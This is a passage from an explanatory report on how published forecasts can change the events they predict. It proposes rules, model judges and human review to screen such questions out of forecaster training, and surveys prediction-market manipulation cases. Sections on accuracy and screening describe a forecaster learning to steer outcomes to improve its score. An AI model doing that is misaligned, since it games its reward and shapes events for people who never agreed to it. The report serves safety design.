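Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. That effect is large, but an exit poll comes close to announcing the result, unlike a forecast made weeks earlier. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment on perceived closeness during the 2010 elections for US state governors. Westwood and colleagues report that postcards about how close a race was had no effect on turnout, though nobody could check whether the recipients had read them. In another study, telephone calls did have an effect on the people they reached.

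A rough calculation gives an influence slope for the voting game. Suppose a race is tied, turnout is 60% on each side, and the final margin has a standard error of 4 points. A forecaster publishes a probability of 0.7 that one candidate will win, instead of 0.5, and everyone who sees the forecast becomes 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote.

- If equal shares of both sides see it, the losses cancel and the slope is zero. This is the most literal reading of the game, in which players reacted similarly whether their team was ahead or behind.
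- If the share who see it is ten percentage points higher among the favourite's supporters, the favourite's margin falls by about 0.28 points and the chance of winning drops from 0.50 to about 0.47. The slope is −0.14.
- If the difference is one percentage point, the slope is −0.014, just inside the cut-off of 0.02 worked out earlier for the Brier score.

The middle case is plausible for a famous forecaster. In 2016, every website that hosted a probabilistic forecast had a left-leaning audience, by Westwood and colleagues' measure. With a forecast 40 points above even odds, a ten-point difference in exposure would have reduced Hillary Clinton's margin by about 0.6 points. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so on these assumptions she would have won Michigan without this effect but still lost the election. In a race with a 12-point lead, the slope would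 be roughly ninety times smaller.

Forecasts may affect not only turnout but also whom people support, especially in primaries, where candidates are similar and party labels don't distinguish them. In *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, Bartels used interviews from the 1980 campaign and found that expectations about who would be nominated affected preferences. But people also expected their favourites to win, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In a survey experiment by Besco (2016), American partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, but this experiment, like Bartels's interviews, measured only what people said.

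A forecast can also change events by influencing a single reader. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that he told Congress about the reopened investigation into Clinton's emails partly because he was certain she would win. No one can say how much of that certainty came from published probabilities, but a screener who considers only ordinary voters would miss this kind of influence.

### Markets

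Forecasts can affect outcomes more directly in financial markets. If the question is whether a price will pass some level, the trades people make after reading a forecast move the price.

On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mishandled partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Experts cited by Westwood and colleagues doubted that this was noise, since little else was happening and it was one in the morning in London, the only market open. Because an error raised the forecast, there is less reason than usual to suspect that accurate information moved both the forecast and the prices. But traders could see the same partial counts, so this remains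 possible, and the evidence comes from only one evening.

The same forecast could therefore have a large slope for a question about that night's bond yields and a near-zero slope for one about who would win the House. There is less evidence on published share tips. *Real-Life Examples* mentions that prices sometimes rise on rumours that Warren Buffett is buying, but gives no measurements.

Prediction markets publish probabilities all day, so they should be a good place to look for influence. Nechepurenko (*Price as Focal Point*, 2026) argues that market prices give a common reference point to donors, journalists and party officials, who respond to them much more than ordinary voters do. Nechepurenko compares three shocks in Polymarket's 2024 contract on a Trump victory. After the June debate, the price jumped 11 cents on the dollar but was up only 2 cents four hours later. After the July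 assassination attempt, it rose 11 cents and stayed there. After Joe Biden withdrew, it fell about 4 cents and recovered half of that.

Nechepurenko combines the persistence of a price move, the agreement among traders and the spread of trading across accounts into a credibility score. The assassination attempt scores highest, at about 0.68, followed by the withdrawal at 0.22 and the debate at 0.15, so it should have changed elite behaviour most. But the paper doesn't measure what donors or officials did afterwards, and two of the score's three components are based partly on guesswork. The paper's formal test multiplies the price's effect on the outcome by the price's volatility, so a price that sat at 0.9 for months would fail it, even if donors had abandoned the other candidate because of that price.

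Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey for a group of US election officials. More than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election if the result differed from market odds. The survey asked about a hypothetical case, but the finding is relevant to questions about whether a losing side will dispute a result.

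### Economic behaviour

Economists can test whether a forecast changes behaviour by giving it to randomly chosen households or firms and then tracking their spending. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the forecast changes an outcome such as national inflation, because a few thousand households are too few to affect it. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, a screener would have to assume how many other people will hear the forecast and whether they will react the same way.

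Economic theory may also change the behaviour it predicts. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which people could keep money or contribute it to a common pool. A strict version of economic theory predicts that nobody will contribute. Most groups gave 40 to 60% of their money, while economics graduate students gave about 20%. Later studies repeatedly found that people trained in economics behave more self-interestedly, but their findings differ on whether the training causes this or selfish people choose the subject.

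Lowe then imagines a cleaner case, in which researchers tell some participants about the prediction of zero. Those participants give 20% and the others give 50%, so if half the participants heard the prediction, the average would fall from 50% to 35%. Despite this large change in behaviour, a total of exactly zero would still be almost impossible, so a question about whether contributions would be zero would have a slope near zero. But the answer to a question about whether the average would fall below 40% could go from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes. The size of a behavioural effect is therefore a poor guide to the slope unless the screener also checks how close the threshold is to the likely result.

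### Predictions by AI

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people act differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice. Participants could take Box B alone or both boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

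In the first two of four experiments, 41 to 45% of people took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when an AI had filled the box, compared with 15 to 26% when a random device had. The odds of this choice were 3.39 times higher with the AI. In a third experiment, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people made the corresponding choice in 27% of cases with an AI prediction, 37% with a human expert's prediction and 11% with no prediction. An AI's predictions can evidently affect people even if they don't think it wiser than a human expert.

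But participants chose without knowing what the AI had predicted, so these three experiments measured the effect of having a prediction at all and can't provide a slope.

The fourth experiment, with 201 people, comes closer. In every round, the supposed AI predicted "only Box B" for one group and "both boxes" for the other, and participants learned the prediction after each of the five rounds. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. By the last round, 30.6% of the group predicted to take both boxes took only Box B. If the groups were equal in size, the 59.2% accuracy implies that about 49% of the other group did the same. Treating the two predictions as forecasts of 0 and 1 gives a slope of about 0.18.

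That number probably overstates the effect of the forecast itself, because the prediction also decided how much money was in Box B. People in the "both boxes" group who took only Box B earned nothing every time, so they could have switched to taking both simply because they learned that it paid more. Naito and Shirado accurately call the pattern self-fulfilling, but a published forecast about an election or a bank doesn't normally determine how much its readers earn.

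### Epidemics and medicine

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that West Africa's Ebola epidemic might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. *Real-Life Examples* quotes an account in which the projection served as a "call to arms" and triggered the international response that helped avoid the worst case. If that account is right, the projection was a self-defeating forecast.

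It is hard to establish that the projection reduced the number of cases. It assumed no further intervention, so a lower final count doesn't show that it was wrong about that scenario. But it may also have overestimated how fast the disease would spread without more help, so part of the gap may be ordinary forecasting error. Governments also had other reasons to act, including the deaths already reported. With one epidemic and no comparison group, nobody can tell how many cases the projection prevented or how the total would have changed with a different forecast. A screener can still reasonably flag a question about total cases, because a forecast could plausibly lead to more funding and treatment, and the stakes are high.

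Predictions can affect outcomes more directly in hospitals, because they can trigger treatment decisions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. It contrasts this with models that predict readmission, where a high predicted risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The paper uses these cases to explain the mechanism and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Hospitals, unlike Ebola forecasters, could measure it because they make the same kind of prediction thousands of times.

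### Accuracy despite influence

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn to be calibrated, however people's responses to the forecasts change events. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Simon and his contemporaries had already proved that suitable forecasts exist, and Perdomo shows how to find them efficiently.

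The method comes from a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The algorithm keeps a tally of its past errors, giving more weight to those made in similar circumstances. If, by this tally, even forecasts of 1 have been too low, it forecasts 1, and if even forecasts of 0 have been too high, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the tally is zero. Errors then can't build up in one direction, whatever the opponent does, so the method also works when the public merely reacts to forecasts. For each new case, Perdomo's finished forecaster uses a version picked at random from those the algorithm went through while learning.

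This works even when a small change in the forecast makes the public's response jump, as long as the forecaster may randomise, but it requires a lot of data. For the simplest test, whether forecasts match outcomes on average, Perdomo's bound puts the error below about 8 percentage points after 10,000 published forecasts, with 95% confidence. Halving that limit takes four times as many forecasts. The bound covers the worst case, so practical results could be much better. But it also assumes that the public keeps responding in the same way, which is doubtful for a forecaster whose reputation is growing.

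Calibration is also a low standard. In Perdomo's own counterexample, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but this forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get. Forecasting 0 would make the event nearly impossible and forecasting 1 would make it nearly certain, so either forecast would score 0.01.

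Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events. That follows if accuracy is the only goal, but screening is meant to keep steering for a better score out of training. The theorem doesn't establish whether the resulting event is good for anyone. Perdomo notes that a developer could instead choose a loss function that favours particular outcomes, but somebody would then have to decide which ones.

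Perdomo adds that a calibrated forecaster that shapes events can look as if it merely predicts them well. Developers therefore can't clear a category of questions for training just because published forecasts about it have been accurate for years.

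## Screening by rules, model judges and human reviewers

A record of accurate forecasts can't clear a whole category of questions, so a developer who wants to screen for influence has to examine the questions themselves. A screen could have three layers: fixed rules, a language model as a judge, and people who review cases that are uncertain or where a mistake would be serious. Developers already use versions of all three for other purposes. FutureSearch and FutureWorld have language models check the quality of questions, and FutureSearch also hired expert forecasters to rate a sample. Neither uses these checks to screen for influence, so the combined screen is a proposal.

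### Rules on observable features

Five features of a question say most about whether a forecast could change the outcome: how many people decide it, whether they would see the forecast, whether they could act on it cheaply and quickly, whether a market price feeds back into the event, and who controls the source that settles the question. (Exchanges that list bets on events use somewhat similar rules against manipulation.)

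A program can read some of this information from existing records. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes records that store each question's source website and expected resolution time, from which a program can work out who publishes the answer and how long readers have to act. Those records don't include who decides the outcome, so a person or a language model would have to add that before the rules could run.

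Flagging a question when the forecast would reach enough of the people who decide the outcome, and they could act before the question resolves, is better than giving one point for each feature and flagging at three points. A forecast influences an event through a chain of steps, and a points total can be high even when one of those steps is missing. A prize jury that deliberates in isolation would get points for being small, for being able to change its mind easily and for controlling the official result, yet no forecast would reach it. For an earnings call, reaching one executive is enough. A bank run requires many worried depositors, but a newspaper can reach them, so a large number of decision-makers shouldn't clear a question automatically.

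Market prices and resolution sources need separate flags because a forecast could also change the outcome through them. Somebody controls the source for almost every question, so the source flag should apply only when that person or agency has room for judgement. Two questions in the appendix to Bosse and colleagues' paper show the difference. One asks whether the 2025 Atlantic season will have at least four major hurricanes, which the weather largely settles. The other asks whether NOAA, the US weather agency, will explicitly classify the season as above normal in an end-of-season communication, which also depends on what an official decides to write.

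Epidemiologists have used something close to a time limit. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts from 13 teams for up to four weeks ahead, but focused their evaluation on the first two weeks because new restrictions would have less effect on those numbers. Their concern was reasonable, because in October 2020 several models correctly predicted that German cases would rise, but the curve then flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and a new testing regime. They wanted to compare models fairly and were not testing whether the forecasts had led to the restrictions, but a short horizon would also limit how much a forecast could change case numbers by prompting restrictions.

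A short horizon keeps a forecast from changing the outcome only if people need longer than that to act on it. FutureWorld looks up outcomes about a day after its models make their forecasts. A day is too short for a vaccination campaign but long enough for an executive to add a word to a script. The rule should compare the time left with the time needed to act, instead of clearing every question that resolves within a week.

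### A judge that must name the path

Rules can identify a small committee, but they can't determine whether its members would care about a forecast. A language model could judge this if it had the question, its terms, some background and a description of how the developer will release the forecast. The model should have to write out who would read the forecast, what they would do differently, how that would change the recorded outcome, and whether there is time for it to happen. If the model can't supply every step, the question passes.

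Asking the judge for a path from the forecast to the outcome has a mathematical basis. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken and colleagues draw causes and effects as a diagram of arrows. If no path leads from the forecast to the outcome, the forecast can't affect the outcome. They also prove that if a path exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that an accurate forecast is possible. Even with a path, though, the effect may be tiny, or two paths may cancel out. A judge that correctly finds no path can therefore rule out any influence, but finding one is only a reason to estimate the size of the effect.

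That estimate is essential because a fluent model can invent a path for nearly any question about people. A judge can make the estimate by putting a number on each step. Suppose that raising a published forecast of a measles outbreak from 0.1 to 0.9 has a 5% chance of prompting an extra vaccination campaign, and that the campaign would lower the outbreak's probability by 20 percentage points. The forecast then lowers the probability by one point on average, and the influence slope is −0.01/0.8, or about −0.013. The path is believable, but the effect is small. These numbers are invented, and a judge's would be partly guesswork, but a reviewer can dispute "5%" more easily than "moderate influence".

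An influence judge could be one more verifier in a pipeline like FutureSearch's, with web access and a single property to judge. FutureWorld's filtering model uses less compute because it reads a short description instead of searching. That might be enough for a question about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but a question about a committee's decision is hard to judge without information about who sits on the committee or how it reaches decisions.

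### Estimating the outcome under different forecasts

A stronger version of the judge estimates the outcome's probability after a published forecast of 0.9, after a published forecast of 0.1, and with no forecast. If these estimates are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.50, the average slope between the two forecasts is (0.62 − 0.46)/0.8 = 0.2.

The estimate with no forecast helps with elections like the one in Chan's model, where a high and a low forecast can lower a candidate's chance by the same amount and so make the slope look like zero. If the estimates for the high and low forecasts match but differ from the estimate with no forecast, the judge should try more forecasts in between.

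Poor wording in these queries can make a forecast appear to influence an outcome when it doesn't. If a developer asks how likely 15 named storms are "given that a leading forecaster says 90%", a sensible judge will raise its estimate because a leading forecaster probably knows something, not because the forecast affects the weather. The instruction has to specify an intervention in which someone drew the published number at random, readers believe it is a genuine forecast, and everything else is the same. The "do" in P(outcome | do(forecast = p)) denotes this intervention.

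A developer can check whether the judge follows the instruction by including questions about solar flares and earthquakes, for which all three answers should be equal. If the judge gives 0.55 after a high forecast of flares and 0.40 after a low one, it is treating the forecast as evidence, and its estimates for other questions are suspect. Equal answers wouldn't prove that the judge can estimate how forecasts influence people, but the test takes little effort and would catch an obvious failure.

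Using the same judge repeatedly isn't a good substitute for using different ones. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent to look up the outcomes of their 1,499 questions, two with identical instructions and one with different ones. The identically instructed copies disagreed on 70 questions, while the third copy disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102. Some of the agreement therefore came from the shared instructions. None of the three would have annulled any questions, but a different model, used on the 131 disputed ones, annulled five. Judging whether a forecast could change an outcome requires estimating a counterfactual, which is harder than looking up an answer, so shared assumptions may well have a larger effect there.

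### LawZero's comparison for harm

The closest published design comes from LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and is meant to prevent harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central model estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before the system gives a user the answer, a guardrail checks what would happen if the user received it.

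Software around the model first looks for a fixed point, a number that would still be accurate after release. The model then estimates the probability of a harmful event that the designers chose in advance, both if the system releases that number and if it releases nothing. The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the number would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead.

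LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The model estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. Log-odds give a lot of weight to rare disasters. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while an equal increase from 50% to 50.9% adds less than 0.04.

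An influence judge would use similar queries, since both designs compare what happens after different interventions on the forecast. But the guardrail tracks a harmful event, while an influence screen tracks the event in the question, so they can give opposite results. The toxin forecast is dangerous, but the question would pass an influence screen because whether the steps work depends on chemistry, which no forecast can change. A warning that prompts governments to stop an epidemic reduces harm and would pass the guardrail, but an influence screen should flag it because it changes the number of cases.

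The guardrail wouldn't work as an influence screen even if the question's own outcome were named as the harmful event. It reacts only to forecasts that make the event more likely, so it would miss those that make it less likely. More seriously, it tests only the number the system is about to release. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, the guardrail would find no effect from an accurate forecast of 0.3, although a forecast of 0 would make the event much less likely and score better. A screen that runs before training has to test the forecasts a model might learn to give, as well as the honest one.

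Bengio and colleagues also note that many releases, each acceptable alone, could be dangerous together, and they suggest that a system might need to spread a risk budget across its answers. Influence could accumulate in the same way. A hundred forecasts about one country's banks might together frighten depositors, even if each has a slope of 0.01 on its own question. Judging questions one at a time would miss this, so a screen should also group questions about the same people or institutions and judge each group as a whole.

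Bengio and colleagues assume that staying silent is the safe choice and say that other situations need separate analysis. The assumption is doubtful for a hurricane warning but holds better for a training screen, because a developer can leave a question out of training and still publish a forecast about it. The guardrail is still a theoretical design, and LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

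### Human review

People should review questions when the judge's estimate falls in a middle range or when judges disagree. They should also review any question where a mistake would do great harm, whatever the judge's estimate. These might include questions about bank failures, wars, epidemics and hostage negotiations.

Two reviewers should assess each question separately, as medical researchers commonly do when choosing studies for a systematic review. Each would write down the most plausible path and a rough slope before seeing the other's answer or the model judge's. If both read the judge's path first, they may agree only because they found the same story persuasive. Written criteria should specify how the developer will release the forecast, how large an effect counts, and what reviewers should do when they can't tell. The criteria should also require reviewers to check how close the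 outcome is to the question's threshold.

FutureSearch's expert review is only a partial template for an influence review, because its forecasters had no rating for influence and Bosse and colleagues don't describe having two people rate each question separately. Influence reviewers could rate each question "pass", "flag" or "can't tell". If the two reviewers disagree or neither can tell, the simplest policy is to flag the question, since the developer loses only one training example.

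Some developers have more than enough questions to allow for that. FutureWorld has about 2,047 questions a day left after filtering and keeps 500, so it could drop three quarters of the 2,047 and still fill a day's batch, although the remaining mix of subjects might be quite different. Chandak and colleagues had already removed about 90% of their questions for other reasons, so any further cut would come from a much smaller set.

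Reviewers' time is a tighter limit. An expert forecaster who checked the outcomes of 100 FutureSearch questions averaged 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. If influence reviews take as long, sending 10% of FutureWorld's 500 daily questions to two reviewers each would require about 22 hours of review a day, and sending half would require more than 100. Human review is therefore practical only if the model judge can settle most questions.

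### Eight questions through the screen

The table applies the three layers to six questions from FutureSearch's appendix and two from FutureWorld's benchmark. It assumes that a well-known forecaster publishes each probability, without any reasoning, while the question is still open. Nobody has run these questions through such a screen, so the entries are illustrative judgements. The hog question originally asked for a price but appears here as a yes-or-no question.

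| Question | Rules | Model judge | Reviewers and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the National Hurricane Center list at least 15 named Atlantic storms by 30 November 2025? | Flag: the agency decides borderline cases | Far-fetched path, slope near zero | No review; pass |
| Will there be at least 3 X-class solar flares between 15 October and 31 December 2025? | Pass | No path | No review; pass |
| Will reported US measles cases reach 2,000 in 2025? | Pass: many people would have to act, and slowly | Paths through vaccination and testing, with opposite effects | Flag if the count is near 2,000 |
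| Will the IMF's board complete its second review of Pakistan's loan programme by 31 December 2025? | Flag: small board, likely to see the forecast | Weak path through Pakistan's borrowing costs | Pass |
| Will S&P add StandardAero to its MidCap 400 index by 31 December 2025? | Flag: small committee, and a share price is involved | Weak to moderate path through the company's market value | Reviewers split; flag |
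| Will at least 10 hostages leave Gaza alive under a negotiated deal by 31 December 2025? | Pass: acting is neither cheap nor quick | Path through negotiators' demands, direction unclear | Flag: very high stakes |
| Which listed words will Google use on its next earnings call? | Flag: few speakers, and a word costs nothing | Strong for some words, near zero for others | No review; flag the uncertain words |
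| Will the price of crossbred hogs in China exceed a set level on 29 April 2026? | Flag: readers can trade | Path through trading, slope near zero | No review; pass |

The rules are too strict on the storm and hog questions. The National Hurricane Center has some discretion over which storms get names, but its staff are unlikely to name one because somebody predicted a busy season. The hog question triggers the price rule, although one forecast is unlikely to move such a large market much in a day. If the rules' flags were final, the developer would lose both questions for little benefit.

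The opposite error, passing a question whose outcome a forecast could change, is more worrying. The hostage question passes the rules because negotiators can't arrange a release easily or quickly. But a forecast could still affect the talks, for example by convincing one side that the other is desperate for a deal. If a pass under the rules were final, the judge would never see the question. The judge should examine every question, and the rules are more useful for identifying high-stakes questions and checking the judge. If the judge clears several questions about small committees that the rules flag, someone should review a sample of them.

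A warning about measles might persuade parents to vaccinate their children, which would reduce cases, or persuade doctors to test more patients, which would increase the number reported. As Boeken and colleagues point out, opposing effects can cancel out, so a judge that names only one could get the direction wrong. The number of cases already reported matters at least as much. If it were 1,990 with a month to go, neither effect would be likely to change the answer, but if it were 1,900, either might.

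A rule that counts decision-makers would give the same result for the IMF and S&P questions. But the IMF's board mainly considers whether Pakistan has met the conditions of its loan, and an outside forecast doesn't change those facts much. The S&P committee considers a company's size, and a confident forecast that StandardAero will join the index could lead traders to buy its shares, raising its market value. Reviewers might disagree about whether this effect is large enough to matter, particularly if the company is close to a size limit.

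The Google question has 22 options, including "Banana", "Alphabet" and "YouTube". Google's executives will almost certainly mention Alphabet, the parent company, whatever anyone predicts, but they can more easily choose whether to say "Banana". The rules treat the question as a whole because the same people control every answer, but the judge can estimate a forecast's effect on each word separately. Splitting the question would let a developer keep the words that executives will say anyway, though a model would learn little from such easy questions.

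### Setting the threshold

A model judge would struggle to measure a slope as small as 0.02, the cut-off worked out earlier for the Brier score. At that slope, changing the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9 would move the outcome's probability by only 1.6 percentage points, and the model's estimates can easily vary by more than that between attempts.

Suppose each estimate has a random error of about 5 points. The judge would then need about 80 pairs of estimates per question for a difference of 1.6 points to be twice its standard error. Four pairs would be enough for a slope of 0.1, which moves the probability by 8 points, but that slope allows the best report to miss the event's resulting probability by up to 5 points. Averaging reduces only random error, so it would not correct a judge that consistently overrates the influence of forecasts on politicians.

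A practical screen could pass questions with an estimated slope below 0.03 in either direction, flag those above 0.1 and send the rest to reviewers. These thresholds are only a starting point. A developer with plenty of spare questions could lower both, and one that publishes forecasts about banks probably should, even if that means losing many harmless questions.

A screen based on the forecast's expected error would be simpler, but it could pass the questions where forecasts have the most influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* reports simulations in which the largest error in the best report grows until the slope reaches about 0.5, then shrinks because the event increasingly follows the forecast. A single slope may also be unreliable for questions with many possible outcomes. Across 948 random five-outcome cases in the same simulations, the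 theoretical limit based on slope exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, while the average error was 0.10. Splitting these questions into yes-or-no parts would make the thresholds easier to apply.

### Flagging for a stated manner of release

Every result in the table depends on how the forecaster releases the forecast. If a developer stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known, as FutureWorld does with its training forecasts, all eight questions should pass, including the one about Google. An "influenceable" label should therefore also record who will see the forecast and when, whose name will be on it, and whether the model's reasoning will accompany it. If the reasoning will be public, the judge needs a realistic sample of it, because the text may affect the outcome more than the number does.

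Private sale is harder to assess than storage or publication. If a developer sells a forecast about an earnings call to a few traders, they may use it to place bets, and the company's executives can see the resulting market price. DL News reported that Coinbase's Brian Armstrong was watching the odds during his company's call, so a forecast sold only to traders could have reached him through those odds. The judge should therefore check for indirect routes before rating a question as safe because the forecast has a small audience.

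Developers often don't know how they will release forecasts when they assemble a training set. To be cautious, they can screen for the widest release they would consider before the questions resolve, though this will flag more questions than necessary. They could also keep separate labels for storage, private sale and publication, and run the judge again when a plan changes. Reviewers wouldn't have to start over, because their written paths would show which steps depend on the audience. If a company decides to publish forecasts that it used to sell only to hedge funds, reviewers can recheck the questions they had passed on the grounds that the people who decide the outcome would never see the forecast.

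## How exchanges screen event contracts for manipulation

No developer has published a screen for influence, but US exchanges have long had to run a related one. Exchanges such as Kalshi let the public trade event contracts, which usually pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Federal law forbids these exchanges from listing contracts that would be easy to manipulate. Their screens look for ways that people with money at stake could interfere, while an influence screen looks for effects of the forecast itself. Both screens require working out who could change the outcome and who records it.

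### The exchange certifies its own contracts

Under *Core Principle 3* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an exchange may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, enforces this standard for both wheat futures and election contracts, but how to apply it to events is still unsettled. In March 2026, the CFTC asked the public in its notice *Prediction Markets* (2026) how to decide whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation and which factors should count.

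Until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before listing a contract. Now it can certify that the contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day, as the CFTC explains in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026). The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* summarises guidance on the information an exchange should provide to show compliance, but the exchange has to provide it only on request. People may therefore trade a contract before anyone outside the exchange has examined the case for listing it.

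That system grew up when event contracts were rare. According to the CFTC, exchanges listed about five a year between 2006 and 2020. They listed 131 in 2021 and certified about 1,600 in 2025, or roughly six every working day. Some filings also cover many possible contracts at once. CFTC staff warned exchanges against these template filings in July 2026. Unchained reported that such filings made it hard to tell whether an exchange had properly assessed each contract's data sources. Automated question writing operates at a still larger scale, and FutureWorld has more questions left after one day's filtering than US exchanges certified in all of 2025.

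If CFTC staff doubt a certification, the CFTC can suspend the listing, but only while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers a petition to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement action against the exchange. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that staff may require the exchange to withdraw a contract from a bundled filing and resubmit it separately.

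The CFTC has a separate power to ban contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It has used this power twice, in 2012 and 2023. The June proposal would set out the factors for such a ban, including one relevant to screening for influence. The CFTC would count it against a contract if only one person, or only people legally barred from trading, had any insight into the outcome and had to keep it secret. The proposal's examples are the location of a military attack and a referee's calls in a particular game. Elections and awards would generally fall outside the ban, though exchanges would still have to certify that those contracts are hard to manipulate.

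The rules are still changing. The CFTC has proposed rules to codify its authority over sports, politics and culture contracts and affirm its view that the states have no power over these markets, Law360 reported in *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

### Who decides and who keeps the record

CFTC staff gave more practical advice in 2026 through advisories, which explain how they interpret existing law. One from March dealt mainly with sport. Staff were wary of contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as contracts on a referee's decisions. InGame reported that they thought contracts on the combined performance of several players over a longer period were less likely to be manipulated. Staff also urged exchanges to settle contracts using official league data or government reports. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they preferred these to a "consensus"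 of sources that the exchange had not yet chosen.

On 22 September staff turned to "mention markets". These are contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone else, as described in *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026). Staff now presume that such contracts are susceptible to manipulation, reports Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, so an exchange that wants to list one has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Staff will consider:

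- whether the person has legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would deter manipulation;
- whether other people could manipulate the outcome by putting pressure on that person;
- whether the conduct is open to public scrutiny and independent checking;
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and its limits on traders' positions for the risks of that contract.

The Coinbase earnings call of October 2025 is a useful test of this list. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, read out words that people were betting on, despite his duties to shareholders and an audience of investors and journalists. Those two constraints make the contract look fairly safe on paper.

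The reason is probably that the list was written with profit in mind. A fiduciary duty may well deter an executive from betting on what he will say, but it does little to stop him from teasing the people who have bet on it. An influence screen has to catch the teasing too, because an executive who responds to a forecast changes the outcome whether or not he profits.

### Traders who controlled the outcome

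On 31 July 2026, the CFTC settled its first case alleging manipulation in a prediction market. George Santos, a former congressman, had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. He traded between 12 and 25 February while posting about his plans on social media, according to Investment Executive's *Ex-congressman traded on State of the Union attendance*. The CFTC found that his statements moved the price significantly, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. Santos neither admitted nor denied the findings, but he agreed to give up $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and accept a three-year trading ban.

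The Santos case is good evidence that a person who controls an outcome can exploit a market in it, but not that the market affected the outcome. The CFTC objected to misleading statements that moved the price, and Santos might have made the same decision about attending if the price had never moved. An influence screener would still flag the question because Santos was well informed and could easily change his plans, which was true even before he traded.

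Kalshi had already disciplined some smaller traders itself. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) describes a political candidate who traded a contract despite having influence over its outcome. Kalshi took back $246.36, fined the candidate $2,000 and suspended them for five years. In another case, an editor for a YouTube channel traded a contract about the channel in August and September 2025. The editor's advantage was inside knowledge, so that case has less to do with changing an outcome.

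The penalties allow a rough estimate of how often an exchange must catch such trades to make them unprofitable. Someone with the candidate's profit and penalty would lose money on average if the exchange caught more than about 11% of such trades. With Santos's figures, it would have to catch about half. (This leaves out the bans and the embarrassment, which may matter more than the money.)

### When somebody changes the record

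It can be easier to alter the record of an event than the event itself. Some Polymarket contracts on the war in Ukraine depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a contract on the town's capture was due to settle. The institute later said the edit was unauthorised, and the news site 404 Media pointed out the link to the betting.

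Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, wrote that gamblers sent him death threats in March 2026 to make him change a story, which he refused to do. He had reported that an Iranian missile struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and a missile that Israel had intercepted would not have counted.

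An exchange that followed the advice to use official data would have avoided both sources. The advice is sensible, but official sources can have discretion too, as NOAA did in the earlier question about how it would describe the hurricane season.

A false record could also mislead a model in training. If a system like FutureWorld took an answer from a wrong map that the institute corrected the next morning, the model would already have learned from the wrong answer. For questions with a fragile source, a developer could wait a few days and check the answer again before computing the reward. Exchanges can't delay as easily because their customers are waiting for their money.

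### The fake polls of 2017

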